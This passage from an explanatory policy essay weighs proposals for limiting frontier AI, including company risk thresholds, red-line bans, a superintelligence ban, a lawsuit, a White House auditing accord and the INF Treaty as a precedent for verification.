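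Some of the facts behind Anthropic's risk judgments can be checked without an expert. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's close reading, points out that the company had to revise an earlier chemical and biological risk assessment after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. A fixed duty to run the filters on all traffic and report any outage within a week would have given staff a reason to check for such a gap much earlier, without requiring them to judge how dangerous the model was.

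### Calls for a ban

Others want governments to take the decision away from the companies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have made no such agreement.

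The call gives examples of possible red lines but leaves the choice to governments. A ban on giving AI control over nuclear weapons concerns a use, and a state either gives a machine that control or doesn't, though checking whether another state has done so is a separate problem. A ban on AI that can copy itself without human approval concerns an ability, so it has the same testing problems as the companies' thresholds. The signatories can agree on both bans in general terms, but only the nuclear ban is close to a workable rule.

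In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

The strongest objection to this ban is that nobody could apply it as written. A developer can't know before training whether a model will count as superintelligent, and by the time anyone can tell, the harm the ban is meant to prevent may already be possible. Somebody would also have to decide when scientists agree broadly enough to lift the ban. Its supporters can reply that a statement of principle isn't a statute, and that a law could use a proxy such as training compute or perplexity. A proxy would make the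 ban enforceable, but it would go out of date, as compute thresholds do.

Anthropic's objection to pausing unilaterally also applies to a ban in one country, but much less to an agreement that covers every serious competitor. Even under such an agreement, a long ban would deprive people of any medicines and other benefits the banned systems would have produced, and that loss would be large if the danger turned out to be small.

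On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

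The lawsuit seeks a ban under a case-by-case standard. "Unfair" is a very broad legal term, so a judge could in principle decide that racing to build a dangerous technology is unfair. But to order the companies to stop, the judge would have to define "the most advanced" models, and would face all the difficulties legislators have in setting thresholds, with less technical help. The order would also bind only the five defendants, while their competitors in China and elsewhere carried on.

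### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. A ban on superintelligence that used this definition would therefore prohibit all AI.

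*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadlines are rules, and on 1 January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But what the auditor must look for is still undecided, and companies must hire one a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm that checks paperwork or one that tests models for months. Unlike a ban, the accord doesn't require a company to stop if an audit goes badly, and a company can withdraw without breaking the law. The accord could still be useful. METR's reviews show that an outside reader can find weaknesses in a company's argument,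 and auditing six companies would be better than auditing one or two, provided the auditors can publish what they find.

### A bright line between rivals

Governments have banned dangerous technology outright before. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The treaty is a fair test of whether such a ban can hold between rivals, because the two countries deeply distrusted each other at the time.

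The ban worked for a long time. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The total ban made their work easier because finding a single missile would prove a breach, whereas under a limit of 300 they would have had to count all the others.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Dan Coats, the American intelligence director, later described how he thought Russia had done it. The treaty allowed some longer tests from a fixed launcher, for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could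 look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the treaty's limit. It displayed the missile in its container in January 2019, but observers could not determine the range by looking at the container. The United States left the treaty that August, also complaining that China had never been bound by it.

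A bright line held between two enemies for years while inspectors could check it. The agreement then collapsed over a disputed measurement close to the limit, with a third competitor outside the agreement. The end of inspections may not have caused the collapse, since relations between the two countries had also become much worse, but it left them with no agreed way to settle the dispute.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Deleting a model might not eliminate it, because a thief could already have copied it onto a few drives. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. INF inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile without learning much about how to build a better one, but an inspector who reads a company's training code learns what its competitors most want to know. Anthropic gave this reason for its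 redactions. A treaty could let inspectors count only chips and the hours they run. Companies and governments would probably accept that more easily, but the inspectors would miss a developer that had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips.
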